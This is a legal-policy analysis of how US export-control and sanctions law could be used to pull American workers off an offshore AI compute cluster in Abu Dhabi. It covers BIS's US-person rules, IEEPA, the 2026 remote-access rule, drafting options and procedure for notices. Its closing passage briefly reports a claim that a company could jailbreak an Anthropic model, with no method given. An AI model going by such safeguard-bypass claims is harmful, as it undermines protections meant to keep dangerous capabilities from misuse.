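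The military-intelligence prohibition works similarly. A military-intelligence end user is, roughly, the intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a country's armed forces. If China's military intelligence rents computing in the Gulf, it still counts as an end user in China. The prohibition doesn't apply if the Emirates' military intelligence rents the same servers, because the regulation does not name the Emirates.

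BIS could change that by rule, because the sixth entry in ECRA's list is not limited to particular countries. It could add the Emirates to the fifth prohibition or write a new prohibition for named Emirati security services. Those services may well become customers at Stargate UAE, since the national security adviser controls G42 and Oracle's chairman has promised that every government agency will be able to connect. Such a rule would have the firmest statutory basis of any new US-person rule for the site, because Congress wrote the relevant words into the statute.

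The order would cover only work relating to the named service, though, so an American who maintained a hall of servers for fifty other customers could argue that her work was unrelated. The order would also put the Emirates on the same list as Belarus a few months after Washington promoted the country to A:5.

### Can the weapons inference carry over to AI?

Chipmaking isn't on the list either, so in 2022 BIS relied on the inference that advanced chips could help China's weapons programs. Because the wording was "could involve," BIS did not have to link any plant to any weapon.

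BIS did not extend this reasoning to computing at the time. The title of its October 2022 rule, given in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), refers to a "Supercomputer and Semiconductor End Use". The rule controlled items bound for Chinese supercomputers, but its notice to Americans covered only chip production.

An inference for AI would most naturally rely on the prohibition on chemical and biological weapons, which applies everywhere. The argument would be that a sufficiently capable model can help someone make a biological weapon, and that people who want one could gain access to a model the cluster trains or runs. On that reasoning, an American who keeps the cluster working could be supporting the development of such a weapon.

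The first step has fairly good support. In May 2025 Anthropic, an American AI developer, released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The chain is also shorter than the one BIS used in 2022, because a model can answer a weapon-maker's questions directly, while an etching machine is several stages away from a warhead.

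The second step is weaker. China has nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and was already under a US arms embargo in 2022. The Emirates has joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and has no such program that is publicly known. BIS would have to argue that somebody else would get the model, perhaps by stealing it or renting access from an operator that had removed the safeguards. That might happen, but the statute refers to "specific" weapons, and BIS could not name a weapon or a weapon-maker here.

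The same inference would cover training in the United States. If training a capable model could support biological weapons, it could do so in Texas, and the prohibition applies worldwide, including to everyone in the United States. BIS would have to explain why the work is more dangerous in Abu Dhabi. It could cite facts about the site, such as who can copy the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), whether the operator screens customers, and whether American inspectors can visit. A notice with these findings would be much stronger than one that relied on the cluster's size.

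So the inference is most plausible if a host state has seized the cluster and is running a model without its developer's safeguards. It is least plausible if an American company is training its own model under its own controls, unless tests of that model have shown something alarming.

A new notice that copied the 2022 text would also cover almost nothing, because that text applies to foreign-made items outside the EAR, and Nvidia's systems are subject to the EAR. The new notice would have to describe activities, such as operating or repairing a cluster, regardless of where the equipment was made. It would also need its own licensing policy, because most maintenance jobs at a data center would fall far short of the "material contribution" to a weapon that requires BIS to deny a license. BIS avoided this problem in 2022 by writing a separate presumption of denial for Chinese plants.

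### Training models for Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already applied the US-person rule to AI training in one situation. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) finds that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in Macau or Country Group D:5 countries, which include China. It lists three activities that may need a license: supplying the chips to a foreign data center that will train models for a company headquartered in one of those places, transferring chips already abroad for the same purpose, and supporting such training as a US person.

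The US-person control could cover Americans in the Gulf because it depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the servers are. If a Chinese company rents part of an Abu Dhabi cluster to train a model, an American who configures the servers may need a license, even if she never deals with China and her employer is Emirati.

But under the statement, she needs a license only if she knows both that her work may assist training for a Chinese-headquartered party and that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warns companies against avoiding the facts. Working for an obvious military customer would therefore probably be enough to show that she knew the model's purpose, but working for an ordinary Chinese internet company might not be.

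The statement also covers only training, which BIS defines as feeding data into a model while an algorithm adjusts the model to improve its output. It doesn't cover an American who helps a Chinese customer run a finished model. The statement adds no new prohibition, and BIS uses "may" throughout, so its legal force comes from the prohibitions in section 744.6(b). An official should confirm that BIS still stands by it after the rule of November 2026. Even if BIS does, the statement doesn't cover a training run for G42, an Emirati ministry or OpenAI.

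### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American computing power abroad instead of buying the chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. The rule took effect on November 19 and created section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

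A party now needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to any data center in the world if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A cluster like the one in Abu Dhabi could cross it with a tiny share of its machines.

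The rule continues to apply after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data center starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change in the use of its chips as an in-country transfer that requires a license, even if the current operator had no part in importing them. Data centers already serving such customers were given 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that data centers run by American companies are not exempt.

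Section 744.24 controls items and their use, but does not appear to control Americans as such. Neither the National Law Review (2026) nor Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) mentions a US-person provision in its summary of the rule. An official should still search the published rule for "U.S. person" and check whether it amended section 744.6 before treating this as settled.

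Even without such a provision, the rule can affect Americans on the site. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to service, use, finance or otherwise deal with a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If an operator rents too much computing to a Chinese company without a license, a technician who knows this and keeps repairing the servers may also be violating the law. Unlike any version of the US-person rule, the prohibition covers foreign technicians as well as Americans.

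General Prohibition Ten could be useful against a host that takes over a cluster. If the Emirati state seized OpenAI's machines, the chips would have a new end user. If that user needed a license and didn't have one, the prohibition would forbid anyone who knew this from servicing the chips. It is less clear whether the new user would need a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to or within the Emirates, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The other four law-firm summaries name only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight may be describing the approvals of July 2026, but only the regulation would confirm this. If G42 took over the machines before April 6, 2027, while its own license-free status lasts, there might be no violation.

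Chip licenses are another source of leverage under ECRA. When Commerce issues a license, it may impose conditions on both Americans and foreigners, and it may later suspend or revoke the license. BIS could therefore allow chips into a cluster only if the operator agreed in advance to stop work on request. The July 2026 rule reduced some of this leverage in the Emirates, because BIS cannot attach license conditions to sales that need no license. The expiry of G42's status in April gives BIS a chance to ask for such terms.

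The authority for section 744.24 is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it regulate cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so. Congress hasn't passed the bill. If a court ruled that BIS cannot regulate access to computing under the present statute, section 744.24 would lose much of its force, and so would any stop-work order modeled on it.

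### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions, lets the President forbid Americans from taking part in transactions that involve foreign property interests. This power is not tied to a list of weapons, but the President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury Department usually writes the detailed rules.

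One of two ways to do this for an offshore cluster is for Treasury to put the owner, say Khazna or G42, on its list of blocked parties. Americans everywhere would then have to stop dealing with the owner unless Treasury gave them permission. The ban would cover individual engineers, software suppliers and banks, and Treasury would not need to mention biological weapons. The listing would also freeze the owner's US assets and prevent OpenAI and Oracle from dealing with their landlord.

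Treasury could instead bar Americans from supplying one kind of service. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Treasury did this in 2022 for accounting and management consulting supplied to anyone in Russia, and in 2024 for IT consultancy and design. An order against "operating, maintaining or repairing" a named data center could take the same form. This kind of ban would suit a stop-work order better than blocking would, because Treasury could issue permits for fire safety and other work that protects people.

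IEEPA has exemptions that might matter at a data center. The President cannot use it to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, the import or export of information and informational materials, or transactions that ordinarily go with travel. An IEEPA order therefore could not stop an American from flying to Abu Dhabi or chatting with a former colleague. The exemptions would not normally cover paid technical work, and Treasury has long maintained that the information exemption protects existing works but not those made to order.

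Models are a harder case because someone who publishes a model's weights, or sends a technical paper to Abu Dhabi, can reasonably claim to be exporting information. In 2020 federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because of the law's exemptions for information. Those exemptions could therefore protect published know-how that local staff use after the American who used to apply it has gone home.

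ECRA applies the same limits, but only to exports, reexports and transfers of items. As section 4813 is worded, they don't restrict the President's power over Americans' activities. This helps the US-person rule only where the rule covers a subject on ECRA's list.

Section 744.6 applies only to activities that no other agency already licenses or prohibits, so a Treasury ban under IEEPA would displace the BIS rule for the same work. The main obstacle to using IEEPA is political. The President would have to declare that an Emirati project he welcomed in person in May 2025 posed an extraordinary threat to the United States. That would be easy to justify if the host had just seized the cluster. But IEEPA would be a poor choice for pausing an American company's training run, because the threat would hardly be foreign.

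### Attempts to add AI to the rules

BIS proposed a partial solution in July 2024 with two draft rules that would have extended the US-person controls from military intelligence to other military, intelligence and security bodies in more countries. The August 2026 text of section 744.6 contains none of these changes, and its fifth prohibition still covers only military intelligence. The proposed intelligence provision excluded countries in Groups A:5 and A:6, so it would not cover the Emirates today even if BIS finalized it unchanged.

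The ENFORCE Act of 2024 is the bill that came closest to what a drafter needs. It would have let the President control Americans' activities relating to certain AI systems, which amounts to a new entry on ECRA's list. A House committee approved it, but it lapsed without passing Congress. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would bar Americans from AI research and development in China or with Chinese entities. It would affect a Gulf cluster only if the cluster had a Chinese partner or customer. Neither bill has changed ECRA's list, which still has the same six entries in the April 2026 edition of the U.S. Code.

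These bills could hurt BIS in court. A company could cite the ENFORCE Act as evidence that Congress thought a new power was necessary and declined to grant it. Courts usually give little weight to failed bills, since bills fail for many reasons, but they may give them more when an agency asked for a power, was refused, and then claimed to have had it already. Companies could already accuse BIS of this over remote access.

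On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas and alluded to unspecified "penalties", according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. Republic World's *'China Will Take All Of Them'* adds that he gave no rate, date or mechanism, and indicated that he had not discussed the idea with his administration. The threat was about where companies build, and neither article mentions staff or any order to leave existing sites. It gives officials no power they could use in Abu Dhabi, and a new tax would ordinarily need an act of Congress.

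The President's threat could still affect a dispute over a stop-work order. ECRA allows controls for national security and foreign policy, so a company might cite his remarks as evidence that the order was really meant to bring investment home. It would help BIS to document its security findings before it acts. In the Gulf, the threat may encourage owners to rely less on American partners. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) argues that uncertainty about US policy could give the region's own technology companies an edge.

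### Objections in court

The most serious objection is that Congress never gave BIS this power. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political significance, and since 2024 judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. A worldwide ban on American work at AI data centers, based on the words "chemical or biological weapons", would be vulnerable on both counts. An order about one cluster, supported by evidence about that cluster, would be much less vulnerable. BIS can also point out that courts tend to be cautious about overruling national security decisions, and that the chipmaking notice has been in force for four years. The notice's age is limited support, though, because no court is known to have ruled on it.

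BIS controls are hard to challenge in court because ECRA exempts BIS's functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually sue agencies. A challenger would have to show that BIS had acted plainly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, and either is harder to prove than the usual claim that an agency's decision was unreasonable. Treasury has no such exemption when it acts under IEEPA, so sanctions would face closer review, although they would rest on a broader power.

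Free speech is the most likely constitutional claim, since teaching Emirati engineers how to train a model might count as speech, though repairing a cooling pump does not. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but a court might not extend that ruling to a company in a friendly country. BIS left published information and the results of fundamental research out of its chipmaking notice, and a drafter could do the same here. An order limited to operating and servicing the cluster would be easier to defend than one that also covered advice, but it would let Americans keep advising foreign data centers.

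Americans abroad might also object that the United States has no right to regulate their jobs in another country. That argument is weak for citizens, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1932 that Congress may impose duties on citizens who live overseas, and ECRA explicitly applies to US persons wherever they are. It is somewhat stronger for permanent residents. If an Indian national with a green card works in Abu Dhabi for an Emirati company, both India and the Emirates could complain that the United States was regulating someone who is neither a US citizen nor in US territory. A US court would still apply the statute, but the two governments might refuse to help enforce it.

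## Deciding which people and which work are covered

Section 744.6 offers two models for an official writing the order. One covers almost any job that helps a listed activity, so copying it might force an American who runs the payroll at the Abu Dhabi campus to resign. The other, which BIS wrote for Chinese chip plants, covers only a few tasks and exempts most Americans who work for American or allied companies. Under that model, an American who repairs the campus's servers could probably stay.

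### A broad model and a narrow one

The broad model is the definition of support in paragraph (b)(6), which covers any job that a person knows may help a listed activity. The eCFR text gives an open-ended list of examples that includes buying, using and selling. A person can provide support without handling any equipment. A recruiter who finds engineers for a missile program, or a lawyer who negotiates its lease, needs a license if she knows what the program is.

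The chip provisions, paragraphs (c)(2) and (c)(3), follow the narrow model. They require a license to authorize the delivery of certain foreign-made items, to deliver them, or to service them. Servicing includes installation, maintenance and repair, but not operation. The weapons prohibitions in the same section list "operation" alongside maintenance and repair, so the omission probably matters. An American who runs an etching machine at an advanced Chinese plant but leaves the repairs to others does not seem to need a license.

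That omission would matter more at a data center. During a training run, engineers assign machines to the job, watch for failures and restart the run from its last saved copy. Others decide which customers get access and how much computing power each receives. Very little of this is repair, but someone who does it well can keep a cluster useful for a long time while other people replace the parts.

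The broad and narrow models also require different knowledge. Under the broad model, a person must know that her work may help the listed activity. Under the narrow model, she must usually know that a particular item is going to, or is already at, a covered plant. An order that named the cluster would establish the required knowledge for everyone on site under either model. It would be less clear that an American had this knowledge if she wrote monitoring software that hundreds of data centers buy through resellers.

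### Why a copy of the chip provisions would miss the cluster

The chip provisions cover only items outside the EAR, so they do not cover the most important machines at an offshore cluster, which are subject to the EAR. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan, and the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to many goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips. Under its new control on data centers with Chinese customers, BIS also does not apply the usual allowance for foreign products with little American content.

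A literal copy would therefore cover what is left, such as foreign-made chillers, generators, transformers and cables. An American might need a license to repair a Japanese chiller but would not need one to replace failed Nvidia boards. An official would want something close to the opposite, since the chiller protects the building and the people in it.

The item-based rules would not fill the gap by themselves. They apply when someone ships a spare board to Abu Dhabi or passes it to a new user. If a technician takes a spare from the storeroom and fits it for the same operator, nothing has been exported and the user has not changed. A US-person rule can cover the technician's labor, so the drafter should include equipment "whether or not subject to the EAR".

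The geographic scope needs changing too. The chip provisions apply to items in Macau or Country Group D:5, and two of the three apply only to plants of companies headquartered there. An order about Abu Dhabi would have to name the cluster or describe it by location and size.

### What BIS exempted and why

No license exception, meaning a standing permission to act without applying for a license, is available for the weapons prohibitions or the chip provisions. Anyone the order does not exempt must therefore apply for an individual license, so its exemptions determine who can lawfully keep working on the day it takes effect.

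The chip provisions exempt clerical work and people who merely carry out someone else's decision to approve a shipment. BIS's brief explanation in the regulation refers to "the policy objective of these controls", which was to keep advanced plants from getting specialist help, and a payroll clerk gives no such help. But the eCFR text limits this exemption to the chip provisions, so a clerk who knowingly keeps the books for a weapons program still needs a license. A drafter who used the broad model and wanted to exempt clerks would have to add that exemption.

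The exemption for published information is sensible, since it would be odd to forbid Americans to send colleagues a paper that anyone can download. It would leave a lot of data center work uncontrolled, because much of the software for running AI clusters is open-source. An American who posted a fix for an open-source scheduling program would not need a license, even if she knew the cluster used the program. If she logged in to the cluster and installed the fix for the operator, she would be servicing the system and might need a license.

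There is also an exemption for US law enforcement and intelligence operations, but a stop-work order would need a wider one. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, and the US government might also want private auditors or chip specialists to inspect the cluster after everyone else had left. The chip provisions exempt government employees and their contractors on official duty for only one category of equipment. Unless the order explicitly exempted inspectors, a cautious contractor might refuse to go.

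The exemption with the largest effect covers individual Americans whose employers are based in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to address its security concerns without "unduly undermining" Americans' ability to work for companies in the United States and closely allied countries.

Two details of the wording matter in the Gulf. BIS looks at where the employer is headquartered and who owns most of it, not where the work takes place. The exemption also covers only natural persons, so an American company still needs a license for work that each of its American employees may do without one.

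### The Emirates' move into Group A:5

Until July 2026 an American at an Emirati company would not have qualified for the employer exemption, because the Emirates was in neither A:5 nor A:6. The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), effective July 10, marks the Emirates in the A:5 column of the EAR's country chart, with a footnote. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) describes the country as added "with an asterisk", which raises the question of whether the footnote keeps the employer exemption from applying.

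The footnote does not appear to limit the employer exemption. It restricts only License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission to send sensitive goods to close partners, which in the Emirates is open only to the government and approved companies. The July rule does not amend section 744.6, and the employer exemption refers simply to Country Group A:5. If BIS copied the exemption into an order about the Abu Dhabi campus, an American who worked for G42 or Khazna could keep working there.

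Placing the Emirates in A:5 would have ended some license requirements for advanced chips, so BIS named the country separately in the July rule to keep them. The rule has no similar provision to keep the controls on Americans who work for Emirati employers. BIS also notes that a company's approval to receive chips does not override the end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR, but this does not narrow the employer exemption, which is itself in part 744.

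BIS may not have considered the point. In explaining the July rule, it discussed license exceptions and missile controls but never mentioned the employer exemption, which currently affects only Americans working with Chinese chip plants. A drafter could fix the problem with one sentence stating that the Emirates does not count as an A:5 country for this order.

The July rule also removed the Emirates from Country Group D:4, and BIS confirms that the missile prohibition in section 744.6 no longer applies to the country. China is still in D:4, so the prohibition still covers a Chinese missile program that rents servers in Abu Dhabi. The rule also lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a license, but this approval does not extend to state-owned companies. If a ministry seized American-owned servers and was their only user, the transfer might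 not violate the item-based rules. General Prohibition Ten, which depends on a violation, might then not apply, and a US-person order could be the main legal barrier to Americans helping the ministry.

The November 2026 rule probably left the Emirates in A:5. The Emirates is not among the five countries for which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds license requirements. Holland & Knight reports a requirement for the Emirates that is separate from the one for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which matches the July arrangement. If BIS had moved the Emirates back into D:4, it would have had little need to name the country separately. Still, the November rule amends parts 740 and 744, which contain the country chart and the US-person rule, so a drafter should check the chart as it stands on the day of signing.

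BIS now warns that it may downgrade a country's status if the country tolerates evasion of the chip rules. If it removed the Emirates from A:5, every American at an Emirati company would lose the employer exemption at once, without any change to the order.

### Five cases at the Abu Dhabi campus

Suppose there are two drafts of the rule. The narrow one requires US persons to get a license to authorize or make deliveries to the campus, or to service equipment there, whatever the equipment's origin. It keeps all of BIS's exemptions. The broad one requires a license for any contract, service or employment that a US person knows may assist the cluster's operation, and has no exemptions.

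| Case | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|
| American manager at an Emirati operator | She may stay | She must stop or get a license |
| US cloud company's Emirati subsidiary | The subsidiary and all its staff may continue, but the parent may not authorize, deliver or service | The subsidiary and its foreign staff may continue, but the parent and any Americans must stop |
| Foreign engineer logging in from Seattle for a US company | He is exempt, but his employer needs a license for repairs | He and his employer must stop |
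| Indian technician in Abu Dhabi working for an Emirati company | He may continue | He may continue |
| American freelancer | It depends on the client | She must stop for every client |

The manager approves orders for replacement servers, which is one of the tasks in the narrow draft, so she is exempt only because of where her employer is headquartered. If BIS dropped the employer exemption but kept the rest of the draft, she could probably keep her job by passing the approvals to an Emirati colleague, because managing people and budgets is not authorizing, delivering or servicing. She would not have that option under the broad draft, because the job itself assists the cluster.

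Her position could change again if her employer became American. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must apply for renewed approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, but the rule does not specify what becoming one requires. If G42 reorganized under US law, it would be a US person, including its foreign branches, and an order could bind the company directly. If it only moved its head office or placed an American holding company above the existing business, the Emirati companies that run the site would remain foreign entities.

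Suppose Oracle runs its part of the site through a subsidiary set up under Emirati law. BIS treats parents and subsidiaries alike when it approves chip sales. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that American companies and their subsidiaries in the Emirates no longer need licenses for AI chips and servers. A US-person order would treat parent and subsidiary differently. Under the narrow draft, an Oracle vice president in Texas who approved a delivery would be exempt as an individual, but Oracle would be breaking the rule. Oracle could avoid this by letting the subsidiary approve its own deliveries, so the order might change little except who approves them.

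The broad draft would cut off more. Oracle could not lend engineers, supply its management software or finance the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's American staff would have to stop work. Its foreign staff could continue if they could manage without the parent. The drafter should settle whether an American company would be providing support merely by keeping its shares, which is unclear. A rule could reach the subsidiary by forbidding an American parent to let a foreign company it controls do the barred work. Treasury's Iran sanctions do this and penalize the parent, but they rest on a 2012 statute that Congress passed for the purpose.

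The engineer in Seattle is a Brazilian on a work visa, and is a US person because he is in the United States. The narrow draft exempts him because of who employs him, but it doesn't exempt his company, which would have to work out which of his tasks count as servicing. Updating a server's firmware probably does, while restarting a training job probably doesn't. The broad draft covers both tasks.

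It would also cover people the drafter had not thought about. An Emirati engineer from Khazna attending a two-day conference in Seattle would be a US person during the visit. If a cooling loop failed at a Khazna data center during the conference, he would need a license to help his colleagues fix it before he flew home. An exemption for short visits, or for emergencies that threaten people's safety, would avoid such cases.

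The Indian technician in Abu Dhabi has no green card, so neither draft applies to him. If he worked for the Abu Dhabi branch of an American corporation, the order would apply to his employer, and his work would stop unless the company got a license. Khazna could then hire him to do the same job on the same machines. Only rules on the equipment itself, like those the MATCH Act would impose on chipmaking tools, can cover him wherever he works.

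His American supervisor could make the change easier for Khazna by spending a week before she left showing him how to diagnose failures, or by recommending him for her post. The narrow draft would permit both, because neither is authorizing, delivering or servicing. The broad draft would prohibit both once it took effect, because training a successor is a service that may assist the cluster. An official who wants the cluster to stay down should deal with handovers explicitly. An official who only wants to get Americans out safely may welcome an orderly handover.

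The regulation itself gives an example like the freelancer's. Under the narrow draft, she could repair servers for Oracle or an Emirati operator without a license, but she would need one to repair the same servers for a Dubai contractor majority-owned by a Chinese company. If the Chinese company held 49 percent, she would not need a license, as long as no other company from Macau or a D:5 country brought the combined share to a majority. The broad draft applies regardless of the client, but a freelancer who works through an online agency may not know where her work ends up, in which case she would not be in breach.

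### What broad wording would cost

The broad draft could also prohibit ordinary use of the cluster. The examples in paragraph (b)(6) include buying and using, and an American company that rents servers at the campus pays for their operation. If the Emirates connects its ministries and hospitals to models there, an American doctor in Abu Dhabi might wonder whether her hospital's subscription makes her job a form of support. BIS probably wouldn't pursue her, but the hospital's lawyers might not want to rely on that. Limiting the order to work that directly helps operate or maintain the cluster would remove most of these worries.

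Allied companies would have a harder problem. SoftBank is a partner in Stargate UAE, so an American in its Tokyo office who worked on the financing would need a license. So would an American who sold cooling equipment to the site for a German manufacturer. Their employers would have to find out which staff are US persons and keep them off the project, much as ASML did in 2022. In some countries, asking about nationality or taking work away because of it can lead to a discrimination claim. A company could also find it simpler to take all its Americans off Gulf projects, including projects the order did not cover.

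The order would harm American workers first. Someone who had spent ten years in Abu Dhabi might lose her job and, because Emirati residence permits are often tied to employment, her home there. A British colleague could legally take over her work, and there is no sign that any ally would issue a matching order to its own citizens.

Foreign employers may also become less willing to hire Americans. Commenters warned the Bureau of Industry and Security about foreign companies designing out American products, and the same concern applies to people. An operator whose American engineers have left within five days has a good reason to fill the next vacancy with someone from India or Britain. Nobody seems to have measured whether foreign chip companies shifted their hiring this way after 2022. If operators in the Gulf did so, there would be fewer Americans for later orders to withdraw.

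A drafter could avoid much of this by combining the models. The order could use the broad definition of support for operating and maintaining a named cluster, keep the exemptions for clerical work and published information, and add one for work that protects people's safety. It could keep the employer exemption for everyone except Americans who work for the cluster's owner, its operator or a company either one controls. The American manager at Khazna would then have to stop, while the American at SoftBank could continue.

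This version has a gap, because Khazna could ask a British staffing company to employ the manager and send her back to her old job. The drafter could close it by denying the exemption to anyone who works at the site or logs in to its systems, whoever pays them. But then the order would again cover Americans whom allied suppliers send to repair their own equipment.

A grace period would soften the effect on those suppliers. In 2023 BIS gave chip-tool makers in the United States and partner countries a temporary general license to give them time to find suppliers outside arms-embargoed countries. BIS could use a similar license to give allied companies a few weeks to replace their American staff at the campus, but the Emirati operator would get the same few weeks unless BIS limited the license to companies unconnected with the owner.

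## Issuing the order and getting companies to obey

Once the order is written, BIS has to notify the people it binds. Under section 744.6, BIS can send a specific notice to a named US person, or it can publish in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. There it can either amend the EAR or issue a separate notice without changing the regulations.

Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give a specific notice. Under the eCFR text, the notice may be oral if a signed written notice follows within two working days. If a company gets the call on a Friday evening, it should have the letter by the end of Tuesday.

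Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that is-informed letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026). An official planning an order for Abu Dhabi should probably call State and Defense anyway, since American diplomats would have to explain the order and American troops are based near the site.

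### A letter or a published notice

A published rule can also be issued quickly. In its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that ECRA exempts it from asking for public comment and from delaying the effective date. Some parts of that rule took effect the day BIS released it. Drafting a public rule takes longer than drafting a letter to one operator, because the rule has to define the cluster, the tasks and the exemptions, while the letter can name a building and a training run. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) remarked that the rule explained why BIS's regulation writers had been so hard to reach for two weeks.

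Letters are also more private. BIS won't confirm whether it has sent one, but recipients often reveal it. In April 2026 Commerce ordered several chip-tool makers to stop some shipments to two plants of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, and the news came out the following week, according to The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments*. A few days of secrecy could still be useful in Abu Dhabi if the official worries that the host would lock Americans out of the control systems, or keep them in the country, before they could act.

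The main weakness of a letter is that it binds only the party that receives it. BIS could write to OpenAI and Oracle, but it could not write to an American engineer at Khazna without knowing her name. A letter to Khazna itself would have no force under section 744.6 because Khazna is not a US person. A Federal Register notice covers the Americans and US companies together. By law, filing a document there counts as notice to everyone it affects, although an engineer in Abu Dhabi who has never heard of it will keep working.

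Letters can also leave competitors under different rules. Nvidia and AMD got letters about their AI chips some weeks before the October 2022 rule, and the companies that build those chips into computers did not know whether they were bound. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained about this unequal treatment. It happened again in 2026, when BIS had to publish guidance on May 31 confirming that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed licenses for advanced chips. An Nvidia official said nothing changed for Nvidia, which already had a letter requiring them. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) adds that the guidance didn't require data centers to stop using the chips or cut off servicing. Companies may therefore assume that servicing is allowed, so a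 stop-work order has to address it explicitly.

A public rule gives more people a reason to object. It also has to go to Congress, which can vote to overturn it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that this requirement covered even a BIS press release announcing the end of an earlier AI chip rule. Rules for particular parties are exempt, so a letter to one company should be too. But a bill that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in April 2026 would make BIS publish such letters and limit them to 60 days unless BIS turned them into formal rules, according to Congress.wiki's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026).

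The right form for the order depends on which of the three purposes it serves. To halt an American company's own training run, a letter is enough. To withdraw Americans from a site that someone else owns, BIS needs to publish a notice, and should send letters to the main operators the same day so that their lawyers don't have to find it themselves. After a seizure, BIS could begin by phoning the operators and publish a notice within the week, since the people it most needs to reach may by then be working for the host.

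### The timetable of October 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, October 7, 2022 | BIS releases the rule, and some item-based controls take effect |
| Wednesday, October 12 | The notice to US persons takes effect |
| Thursday, October 13 | The Federal Register publishes the rule, and BIS holds a public briefing |
| Friday, October 21 | The controls on AI chips and supercomputers take effect, and a temporary general license begins |
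| Friday, October 28 | BIS publishes its first written answers |
| January 25, 2023 | BIS is still considering revisions to make the rule clearer |
| April 7, 2023 | The temporary general license expires |

The notice took effect five days after its release, but a weekend and Columbus Day left American companies only one ordinary working day, the Tuesday, to prepare. The briefing came a day after the notice took effect. There, Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, said that BIS had received over 100 questions so far. When someone asked whether an American passport holder working at a chip plant was a US person, she referred companies to the definition in the regulations.

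Clarifying the rule took much longer than issuing it. The exclusion for clerical staff first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), where BIS also promised to consider "appropriate revisions". BIS repeated that promise word for word three months later in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). It put the exclusion into the regulation only in October 2023, so companies that wanted certainty about their American staff had to wait a year.

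BIS does not always move so fast. Its two chip rules of October 2023 mostly gave companies 30 days after the text went on public display, Export Compliance Daily reported. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after its filing on Monday, November 16, according to Morrison Foerster, but it gave data centers that already had Chinese customers the 90-day grace period. So a few days is realistic for a published notice whose text is finished, though BIS has tended to allow more time when services are already running.

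### The letter to Anthropic

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, which had just released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a license. Another company had told the government that it could "jailbreak" Mythos (bypass its safeguards). An administration official told Axios that officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when it did not (*Scoop*, 2026).

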